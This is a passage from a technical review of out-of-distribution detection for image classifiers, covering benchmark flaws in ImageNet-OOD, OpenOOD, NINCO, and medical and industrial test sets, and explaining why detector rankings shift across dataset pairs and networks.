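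The three measured FPR95 values are close to that figure, which supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors had mostly separated images by source. However, the same calculation predicts an AUROC of 93.5%, and the measured values are 3 to 5 points lower, so the relabelling is probably not the only reason for the drop.

Their benchmark also includes auxiliary training images that mix known and unknown classes. Images collected automatically from the web would be mixed in the same way, and ordinary outlier exposure would then teach the network to be uncertain about some of its own classes. Yang and colleagues grouped images by their features, added unlabelled images to a known class when that class dominated their group, and treated the rest as outliers. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*,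 still use this setting, but discard images that they can't confidently assign to either the known classes or the outliers.

### ImageNet-OOD

Larger images and more classes don't remove these problems. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found known classes in several outlier sets for ImageNet. One included "pastry dough", although "dough" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes. Other sets avoided such overlaps but used photographs from different sources, which brought back covariate shift.

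Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from the larger ImageNet collection, so that the outliers and the in-distribution images came from the same source and were collected in the same way. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. They removed the 1,000 standard classes and every class above or below them in this hierarchy. The broader class "frozen dessert", for example, can include pictures of the standard class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy is unreliable for them. The class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't link the two.

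Other ambiguities came from classes too close to known ones. If a classifier knows only dogs and vehicles, it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as a new example of a known category. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues excluded broader groups around the known classes. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the standard ones. This removed pairs such as violas and violins, and the class "aqualung", whose pictures nearly all show a scuba diver. After a final six-hour check, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

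Nine detectors were tested on 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit uses the largest logit, and Max-Cosine uses the largest cosine between the features and a class's weights. KNN measures the distance to nearby training features. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside their main directions, while ReAct and ASH-B alter the features before computing a score. The table gives average AUROC. The first two columns use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution (ID) data. OpenImage-O is an earlier outlier set from another source. The last column uses sketches of the known classes as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers.

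| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

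On OpenImage-O, the best detector, ASH-B, beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B fell slightly behind MSP, and the largest lead any detector had over MSP was 0.9 points. The source of the photographs may not explain the whole change, because the two sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no plants or animals.

The last column gives more direct evidence about covariate shift. Every AUROC is below 50%, so the detectors tended to score a sketch of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP had this problem least. The result is a failure if the detector is meant to flag new objects, though it might be welcome if the goal is to flag unfamiliar drawing styles.

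Yang and colleagues also compared new classes, from ImageNet-OOD, with known classes shown in other styles, from ImageNet-R. They measured distance from the training images using a network trained on a separate collection of photographs. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the changes in style better than the new classes.

Even a change in zoom could affect detection scores. In one example, a classifier recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence before zooming in and 98% afterwards. MSP still scored the zoomed picture as more in-distribution than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. With energy, that share fell from over 99% to 83.7%, and with ViM and ReAct it fell to about 61%.

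Another check applied the detectors to networks with random weights. Because these networks were untrained, AUROC should have been near 50%. It was near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet images as outliers and accept noisy ones as ID, which shows that some image changes affect the scores even without training.

Max-Logit and MSP ranked unknown objects almost identically, but Max-Logit had a small advantage because it gave higher scores to known objects that the classifier had mislabelled. This improves AUROC when every known object counts as ID, but it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch. When Yang and colleagues counted both mislabelled images and unknown objects as cases to catch, AUROC was 86.9% for MSP and 84.1% for Max-Logit. MSP was the best of the nine detectors on every dataset they tested this way.

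### What far-shift tests are still good for

Obvious outliers do occur in practice. A camera can fail and send noise, or someone can upload a photograph to a program that reads handwritten digits. A detector that misses such inputs has failed, even if it detects unfamiliar breeds of dog well. Low-level cues are legitimate evidence in these cases, because an operator needs to know about the noise. The resizing noise in the LSUN and TinyImageNet files is different, because it came from the way the benchmark was prepared.

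Ahmed and Courville allow that far-shift tests may have some value as "very preliminary reliability certification" and for finding strange failures. For example, generative models assigned high likelihood to images of house numbers, a failure that a test on similar photographs could easily have missed.

Testing only on near shifts can also lead to the wrong choice of detector. In Tack and colleagues' results, MSP beat rotation prediction by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 but lost to it by 9 points on SVHN. Someone who mainly expects inputs very unlike the training images could reasonably prefer rotation prediction.

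## What unified benchmarks found

Papers rarely tested detectors on the same dataset pairs, so readers could seldom compare two detectors by their published figures. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning conferences and found no consistent pattern. Several papers still used the badly resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files, and some trained or tuned their detectors on the same outliers they then used for testing. Researchers in open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with much the same goal, compared their methods separately, often on splits of a single small dataset.

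Yang and colleagues released the first version of OpenOOD in 2022 to test all these detectors under the same rules. It included 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four of which tested OOD detection on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They objected that scores on some older tests were already above 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% meant little, and that papers prepared the same images in different ways.

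Version 1 reported results from only one training run. It also trained methods such as outlier exposure on auxiliary outliers whose classes overlapped with those of the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues later said this overlap had silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary, even though the overlap should have favoured the methods that used it.

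### The rules of version 1.5

Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It covers about 40 methods and four in-distribution datasets, including ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that requires less compute for experiments.

| ID data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
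| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The benchmark researchers left out the badly resized files. For CIFAR-10, they also removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures that overlapped with the known classes. Except on full ImageNet, they trained three networks for each method and reported the spread of results.

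If a detector has adjustable settings, the software tries several values and keeps those with the best AUROC on separate validation outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 OpenImage-O images, also separate from the test images. The auxiliary training outliers must also come from different classes than the test outliers.

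These rules prevent the kind of tuning that helped ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector in their original papers. Some information about the test data can still leak into tuning, because the validation outliers come from the same source as one of the test sets. For example, someone who tunes a detector for ImageNet uses some OpenImage-O photographs for tuning and others for testing.

The ImageNet groups, which partly reflect how hard existing detectors found each dataset, also changed between versions. Version 1 listed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far shifts for ImageNet. Version 1.5 also lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far shifts.

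### The older detectors under common rules

Each cell below shows the average AUROC on near outliers, then on far outliers. The classifier is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector is KNN from the ImageNet-OOD tests. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing its score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
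|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4 / 73.9 | 46.3 / 66.0 | 54.3 / 69.3 | 49.7 / 67.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
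| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

ODIN scored below MSP on all four near groups and on CIFAR-10's far group, the kind of test for which it had become known. On CIFAR-10's near group, it trailed MSP by 5 points. Its AUROC there varied by about 2 points between training runs, so the deficit is unlikely to be due to one unusual network. ODIN still clearly outperformed MSP on far shifts elsewhere, with 89.5% on ImageNet against 85.2% for MSP.

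The Mahalanobis detector fell further. Using only the final features, it scored below MSP in every column, and the version using several layers scored lower still. On near outliers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the multi-layer version did slightly worse than random guessing.

Version 1 had not paired the CIFAR datasets with SVHN, but version 1.5 did, so its leaderboard includes the pair that had made several detectors look nearly perfect. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, reprint its results for each outlier dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as outliers, AUROC compares as follows with the figures from 2018:

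| Detector | Lee and colleagues | OpenOOD leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.1% | 66.6% |

MSP went from last to first. Lee and colleagues had tuned ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector on house numbers, while OpenOOD tunes on TinyImageNet photographs, so removing the leakage probably explains part of the change. It may not explain all of it, because the networks differ too. The implementation also matters a great deal. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) reran the several-layer Mahalanobis detector on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks and got 91.3%, about level with MSP.

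Their rerun also shows that FPR95 is still confusing. For MSP on this pair, they report an AUROC of 91.3% and an FPR95 of 53.3%, while the leaderboard lists 91.5% and 25.8%. The FPR95 values probably differ because Krumpl and colleagues count ID images as positive, while OpenOOD counts outliers as positive.

Ranking detectors on SVHN's house numbers alone can still be misleading. Krumpl and colleagues tested 23 detectors, including FeatNorm, which measures the size of the activations in one block of the network and chooses that block using jigsaw puzzles made from ID images. FeatNorm had the highest AUROC on SVHN with either CIFAR dataset as ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it scored 93.4% on SVHN, about 14 points above MSP's 79.0%. When the outliers came from CIFAR-10 instead, a near shift, FeatNorm scored 45.6%, which is worse than guessing, while MSP scored 78.5%.

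### No single winner, and slow progress on near shifts

No method led on all four in-distribution datasets. ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet but trailed MSP by more than 12 points on both CIFAR-10 groups. On near shifts, the nearest-neighbour detector beat MSP on CIFAR-10 but fell 5 points behind it on ImageNet.

Methods that change the training had a similar problem. LogitNorm, which trains the classifier on logits rescaled to a fixed length, reached 92.3% on near shifts and 96.7% on far shifts for CIFAR-10, well above every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet it scored 74.6% on near shifts, less than MSP. Generalized ODIN also did well on far shifts for the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet it was 5 points worse than MSP on near shifts and no better on far ones. Some of these methods also make the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with CSI labelled only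 61.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 77.3% after standard training.

Outlier exposure had the best near-shift results on both CIFAR datasets, at 94.8% and 88.3%. Its auxiliary images came from other ImageNet classes, so they closely resembled TinyImageNet, which is half of the near group. It scored 89.0% on ImageNet-200's far group, slightly below MSP. Zhang and colleagues concluded that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers look like them.

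On ImageNet, detectors that did better on far shifts tended to do better on near shifts too, but by much less. Replacing MSP with ASH raised far-shift AUROC by 10.5 points, closing about 71% of the gap to a perfect score. Near-shift AUROC rose by 2.2 points, closing 9% of its gap. Near shifts are harder, but Zhang and colleagues also suspect that researchers mostly designed their methods on far-shift datasets.

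How the classifier was trained affected near-shift detection about as much as the choice of score did. AugMix blends each training image with randomly altered copies of itself and was not designed for detecting outliers. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with ASH, near-shift AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in their comparison.

### The same detectors on other networks

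The order of the detectors on ImageNet depends heavily on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tried two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a set of patches. Both classify ImageNet pictures about 5 points more accurately than the ResNet-50, but they showed no clear advantage for detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues give the results for individual detectors. Krumpl and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 with the same layout but newer weights, from a different training recipe. Averaging their results over the same five outlier datasets makes all four networks roughly comparable (near, then far):

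| Detector | ResNet-50, older weights | ResNet-50, newer weights | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 72.5 / 81.5 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.3 | 76.5 / 93.7 | 79.0 / 92.6 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 86.4 | 80.8 / 88.2 | 80.1 / 92.6 | 78.3 / 92.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 / 90.2 | 70.6 / 88.7 | 74.1 / 90.8 | 71.6 / 89.4 |
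| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 68.0 / 75.8 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |

ASH is the best of the five in the first column and the worst in the other three. Its figure for the newer weights comes from the better of two versions; the other scored 36.0% near and 30.0% far. The Mahalanobis detector is last by a wide margin in the first column, but it has the best far-shift result in the second and ties for the best in the third.

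The second column is the most troubling for leaderboard readers. The Mahalanobis detector improved by 19 to 21 points with new weights, although the ID data, outliers and architecture stayed the same. Krumpl and colleagues fitted its means and covariance on a fifth of the training images, but that seems unlikely to explain so large an improvement. A rank on OpenOOD's ImageNet leaderboard therefore applies to a detector paired with one particular trained network. Zhang and colleagues suspected this, noting that most post-hoc detectors had been designed around convolutional networks such as ResNets.

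### When altered images of known classes count as ID

The standard tests compare clean ID images with outliers. Full-spectrum detection adds altered pictures of known classes to the ID side, on the view that a blurred dog is still a dog. Zhang and colleagues used three sources for ImageNet:

- 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, sampled evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths;
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles;
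- ImageNet-V2, a newer sample of photographs of the same classes.

The outliers stay the same, so any drop comes from the added images. Near-shift AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. For MSP, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near shifts and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far shifts. The detectors were evidently responding to changes in image quality and style as well as to new classes.

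MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups and looks for images that fit none of them, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Its score was below MSP's before the drop but well above it afterward. The best near-shift result, 69.7%, came from a classifier trained with AugMix and paired with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

On the enlarged ID set, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it mislabelled nearly half of the images that the detector was supposed to accept. A hospital that wanted to know when not to trust the classifier might find many of the detector's flags on these images useful. But if the detector can't distinguish a blurred dog from an unknown animal, the operator won't know from a flag which problem has occurred.

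### Known objects inside the outlier sets

Known objects, meaning those from classes the detector should recognize, also appeared in outlier sets used with ImageNet, as they had in TinyImageNet, and OpenOOD uses some of the affected sets. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random pictures from each of a dozen outlier sets for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including any in the background. They ignored unclear cases. They found known objects in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Only OpenImage-O, at 4.9%, and a set of iNaturalist plants, at 2.5%, were fairly clean. Version 1 of OpenOOD had used part of Species as outliers and described its ImageNet sets as carefully curated.

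Some of these pictures belonged to classes that clearly match an ImageNet class. "Hayfield" in Places overlaps with ImageNet's "hay", and "underwater" scenes mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. Other pictures had labels that match no ImageNet class but happened to include an object from one, such as a picture of a zebra labelled "striped" in Textures.

Outlier pictures that also contain known objects can lower the better model's score. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a flying fox, a true outlier, hangs in front of some oranges, an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded a failure to flag the picture. A weaker ResNet-50 mislabelled the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the benchmark counted it as detecting an outlier. After Bitterwolf and colleagues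 removed the contaminated pictures from four popular sets, both MSP and the Mahalanobis detector did substantially better, and the Mahalanobis detector gained more. On Species, more than 85% of the pictures that one strong detector appeared to miss contained known objects.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the damage. Suppose a share $p$ of the supposed outliers show known objects, and a perfect detector scores them like any other ID images. It then ranks those pictures correctly against ID images only half the time, so

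$$\text{AUROC}=(1-p)\times 1+p\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{p}{2}$$

With $p=0.416$, a perfect detector would score about 79% on SSB-hard. The highest score that Krumpl and colleagues report on it with a ResNet-50 is 75.5%. OpenOOD uses 980 of the set's 1,000 classes, so its value of $p$ may differ a little, but bad labels probably explain some of the slow progress on ImageNet's near shifts. Among the SSB-hard pictures their detector most confidently accepted, Krumpl and colleagues found a "cruise liner" matched to ImageNet's "ocean liner", a "hot air balloon" matched to "balloon", and an ordinary pizza labelled "black olives".

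On Textures, the worry is instead that some detectors score too high. By the same formula, a perfect detector should score about 87%, or 90% on a version without four obviously overlapping classes. But with the newer ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues measured 93.6% for the Mahalanobis detector and 95.0% for ViM. To score that high, a detector has to flag many pictures that contain known objects. It may be responding to the look of close-up patterns, which is a covariate shift.

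Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid these problems. It contains 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, more than half of which are species from the Species dataset. The researchers checked every picture themselves and discarded it if they saw any part of a known object or couldn't decide. To help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they were shown a vision transformer's five best guesses for each picture. They may therefore have missed some known objects that the transformer also missed.

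They interpreted ImageNet's labels strictly. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because one keyword for that ImageNet class is "orangutan", even though the class's scientific name refers to the Bornean species. They allowed northern elephant seals because these are not sea lions and lack sea lions' visible ears.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on NINCO with many different networks, few improved consistently on MSP. They also made a set of "unit tests", artificial images of the kind a broken camera might produce. Many detectors did poorly on these, particularly some of those that worked well on photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues still had to choose which classes to include in NINCO. They point out that nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might turn up in use, so they aimed for variety and difficulty.

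### The standings in 2025 and 2026

Newer post-hoc detectors mostly follow the same pattern. SCALE, a successor to ASH that rescales activations, raised the ResNet-50's results on ImageNet to 81.4% for near shifts and 96.5% for far shifts. But on CIFAR-10's far shifts it scored 86.4%, lower than MSP's 90.7%.

Yahiaoui and colleagues' own detector, BBAS, groups the training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of many internal measurements in each cluster. It scores a new image by how many of its measurements fall outside those ranges. One version, which averages the score over the classes according to their softmax probabilities, changed AUROC relative to MSP as follows:

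| ID data | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.3 | +10.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.2 | +4.7 |
| ImageNet | +2.6 | +9.9 |

BBAS is unusually consistent on far shifts, but on near shifts for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 it matches MSP, a 2016 baseline that uses the largest softmax probability. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 post-hoc detectors in 2026, and the best on CIFAR-100's near group was GEN, which uses several of the softmax probabilities. It averaged 81.3%, only one point more than MSP.

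Krumpl and colleagues' detector, PRISM, had the best overall average in that comparison. It joins features from early, middle and late layers into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which ID images vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. It needs no outliers for tuning and uses the same settings everywhere.

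On CIFAR-100, PRISM's overall AUROC was 86.6%, compared with 78.6% for MSP. That average gives equal weight to near, far and "extreme" outliers. Krumpl and colleagues added the extreme group, which consists of tissue slides and pictures from an industrial sorting machine. PRISM beat MSP by about 20 points on the extreme group and 11 on the far group, but lost by 6 on the near group. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, PRISM scored 70.6% and MSP 78.5%. On that network, MSP would be the better choice for detecting unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, despite its lower overall average.

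### Medical and industrial images

Two newer benchmarks use images other than everyday photographs. One of them, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), has three medical tasks: MIDOG (microscope images of tissue), PhaKIR (video from keyhole surgery), and OASIS-3 (brain scans). The near outliers for PhaKIR come from other operations with different instruments, and the far outliers include pictures of eye surgery and of the digestive tract. For MIDOG, the near outliers are tissue images from other domains in the same collection. A detector scores higher on MIDOG for flagging this kind of change, which it might have to ignore in full-spectrum detection.

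The industrial benchmark, *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), comes from the designers of PRISM. It contains 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes, all taken with a single prototype sorting machine. In one of its four tasks, the classifier sorts almonds, including blanched ones and shell fragments. Other foods serve as near outliers and non-food objects as far outliers. Because they were photographed on the same machine, both kinds of outlier share the camera and lighting of the ID images.

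In their later comparison of 23 detectors, Krumpl and colleagues ran all three benchmarks. These are average AUROCs, again with an extreme group included:

| Detector | OpenOOD | OpenMIBOOD | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| ASH, better version | 77.0% | 68.9% | 76.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
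| Mahalanobis, final features | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

MSP failed on the surgical videos despite its higher medical average, scoring 40.0%, and energy scored 32.9%. Both tended to rate the outliers as more familiar than the operations the network had trained on. On the industrial task of sorting wheat, MSP scored 39.9% and energy scored 26.1%.

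The original Mahalanobis detector does poorly on OpenOOD's ImageNet leaderboard but is among the best on the medical benchmark. The multi-layer version leads the medical benchmark with 98.4%, but it needs real outliers to set its layer weights, so this result applies only if a hospital already has suitable examples. Relative Mahalanobis, which was meant to improve detection of near shifts in photographs, scored more than 20 points below the original on medical images. A hospital that chose the top detector from a natural-image leaderboard could easily have got one that performed worse than chance.

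PRISM is impressively consistent across the three benchmarks for a detector with fixed settings, and its designers also tuned the rival methods on each benchmark. They support its lead with statistical tests that treat 140 sets of results as separate units. But the same outlier datasets recur throughout, and Textures, for instance, appears in all ten ID tasks. The tests therefore show that PRISM's lead on these datasets is not due to chance, but not that it would extend to outliers in general.

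### What the benchmarks leave out

OpenOOD mainly tests image classifiers. To test another use, Zhang and colleagues applied three detectors to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, with textures and scenes as outliers. MSP scored 58.4% on textures and 39.7% on scenes, while energy scored 45.3% and 63.7%. The researchers found it encouraging that at least one detector worked to some extent on each outlier set. But a user would have to know the kind of outlier in advance to choose the right detector.

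*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard out-of-distribution benchmark for object detection, in which a network draws boxes around the things it recognises. It found familiar problems, such as people and dining tables in the supposed outliers. It also found that out-of-distribution detectors score only the boxes. If the network draws no box around an unknown object, such as a camel on the road, the object is left out of the AUROC and the miss doesn't lower the score. In one outlier set, a network trained on driving scenes drew no box around any unknown object in 59% of the pictures.

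Montoya and colleagues removed the overlaps and sorted the outliers by similarity to the training classes. Networks located similar objects, such as foxes and zebras, more often than dissimilar ones, but they also mistook the similar objects for known classes more often. AUROC usually improves for classifiers as outliers become less similar to the training classes, but here such an improvement could hide a growing number of objects that the network missed.

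OpenOOD also has no detectors that use likelihoods from VAEs or flows. Zhang and colleagues explain that these detectors need their own architectures and training, have not been shown to work at ImageNet's scale, and generally do less well than classifier-based detectors. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the proposed fixes to likelihood-based detection work when all detectors are tested the same way.

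The last weakness, common to any public benchmark, is that the test outliers are fixed and everyone can download them, so researchers can fit their designs to them even without tuning a setting on them directly. Yahiaoui and colleagues, for example, compared versions of BBAS on the CIFAR test outliers and then used two convolutional layers for the CIFAR datasets but one for ImageNet. They did this openly and passed over a three-layer version that scored 2 points higher on CIFAR-100's far shifts, so the effect on their results is probably small. Across dozens of papers, though, researchers publish and build on the designs that look good on the same few outlier sets, and OpenOOD's separate validation data can't prevent that.

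## Why the best detector changes with the dataset pair

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 dataset pairs and concluded that none of the three is inherently better than the others. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues also found no single best detector in OpenOOD v1.5.

### Sixteen pairs and two amounts of training data

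They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The outliers came from the same three datasets and from CelebA, TinyImageNet, LSUN and STL-10, and they dropped pairs that share many classes. They did not use outliers for tuning, and they ran both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without input perturbation. ODIN used a temperature of 1,000, so it ranked images by the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. The Mahalanobis detector used only the final features.

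They added their own detector, POD (pairwise OOD detection). It takes 20 training images from each class, averages the squared feature distance from the new image to each class's 20, and uses the smallest average. It needs no covariance matrix.

The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another. It gives separate counts for all the training data and for a tenth of it.

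| Comparison | All data | A tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beat MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beat MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beat ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beat MSP | 13 | 13 |
| POD beat Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No detector beat another on all 16 pairs, but that is a strict standard. With all the training data, both ODIN and Mahalanobis usually beat MSP, so someone with a large dataset could reasonably have preferred either one to MSP.

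ODIN beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but by only 0.4 to 2 points, and it lost by 6.7 points with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CelebA as outliers. Its AUROC averaged 88.5% over all 16 pairs, against 88.4% for MSP. Mahalanobis averaged 89.9%. It lost to MSP on two pairs, both with CIFAR-100 as ID data and photographs of similar everyday objects as outliers.

The pairs are also less varied than you might expect from their number. Six use classifiers trained on SVHN, where the detectors scored within about a point of one another, and six use the badly resized TinyImageNet and LSUN files.

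Win counts exaggerate how much the ranking changed with a tenth of the training data. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only three pairs, but their averages were almost equal, at 77.6% and 77.8%, because Mahalanobis won two of those pairs by wide margins. Both had SVHN's images of house numbers as the outliers. Mahalanobis scored 89.7% to ODIN's 55.5% with the CIFAR-10 classifier, and 82.3% to 52.8% with the CIFAR-100 one. So with little training data, Mahalanobis was much better than ODIN at detecting house numbers but usually worse at detecting photographs.

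Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to the covariance matrix. With 512 features, it has 131,328 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images when the training set is a tenth of CIFAR-10. POD's wins over Mahalanobis support this explanation, because POD uses the same features. But the classifiers also got much worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, so the features themselves probably carried less information.

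### Two toy datasets that reverse the order

Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that such reversals needn't come from implementation details. On each dataset, they compared MSP, computed from a linear classifier, with the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classified the ID test points perfectly.

In one dataset, the ID classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers are a cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly halfway between the classes, near (−6, −6). The class centres are about 5.7 units from this boundary and the centre of the outliers is about 17.7 units from it, beyond the second class. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance $d$ from its boundary. If the top probability is

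$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

the class centres get 0.9965 and the outliers' centre gets 0.99999998. MSP ranks every outlier above every ID point, which gives an AUROC of 0%. The distance score gets 100%, because the outliers are about 12 units from the nearest class.

The other dataset places the outliers near the boundary. One class consists of nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The outliers lie around the origin, closer to the boundary than any ID point, so the classifier is least confident about them and MSP gets 100%.

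The distance score gets only 32.5%, because many ordinary test points are farther from their nearest training point than the outliers are from theirs. The outliers are about 1.1 units from the centre of the stray points. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.7 units apart in one class and 1.0 in the other, and only half of all the points are used for training.

This failure comes from the nearest-point rule more than from distances in general. POD's rule averages the distances to the points in each class and takes the smallest average. When Tajwar and colleagues used it instead, AUROC rose to 100%. Averaging over both classes together gave 0%, because the outliers lie between them. No rule was consistently best on real images either. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, POD's rule was the best of the three on SVHN and the worst on LSUN.

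The toy datasets prove that the order can reverse, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's result on generative models already implied for any score. They don't show how often it reverses in practice. Some evidence suggests that detectors for real images respond to different properties. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long et al. (2024) gradually increased the semantic shift. Most detectors improved as it grew, but GradNorm, which uses gradients, depended on it less. Some detectors also flagged images with a strong covariate shift.

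Training can also change how detectors rank by moving the outliers' features. *GEODE* (2026) attributes the failure of nearest-neighbour detection under the PFS training method to this movement. On CIFAR-10, only 7.3% of the outliers' squared feature length lay in directions that the classifier's last layer uses.

### What a feature distance measures

Li and colleagues make the more radical argument that changing the score can't solve the problem, because training only on ID classes doesn't require a classifier to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A feature score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

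A simple example is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but when dogs were the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and this one's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats.

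A classifier with only three classes is an extreme case. An ImageNet classifier learns far more detail because it has to tell many breeds of dog apart. Li and colleagues therefore tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on each network's features to separate ImageNet images from a particular set of outliers, then tested it on new images from both. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the harder outliers. They call its remaining error irreducible because it comes from features that look the same for both groups.

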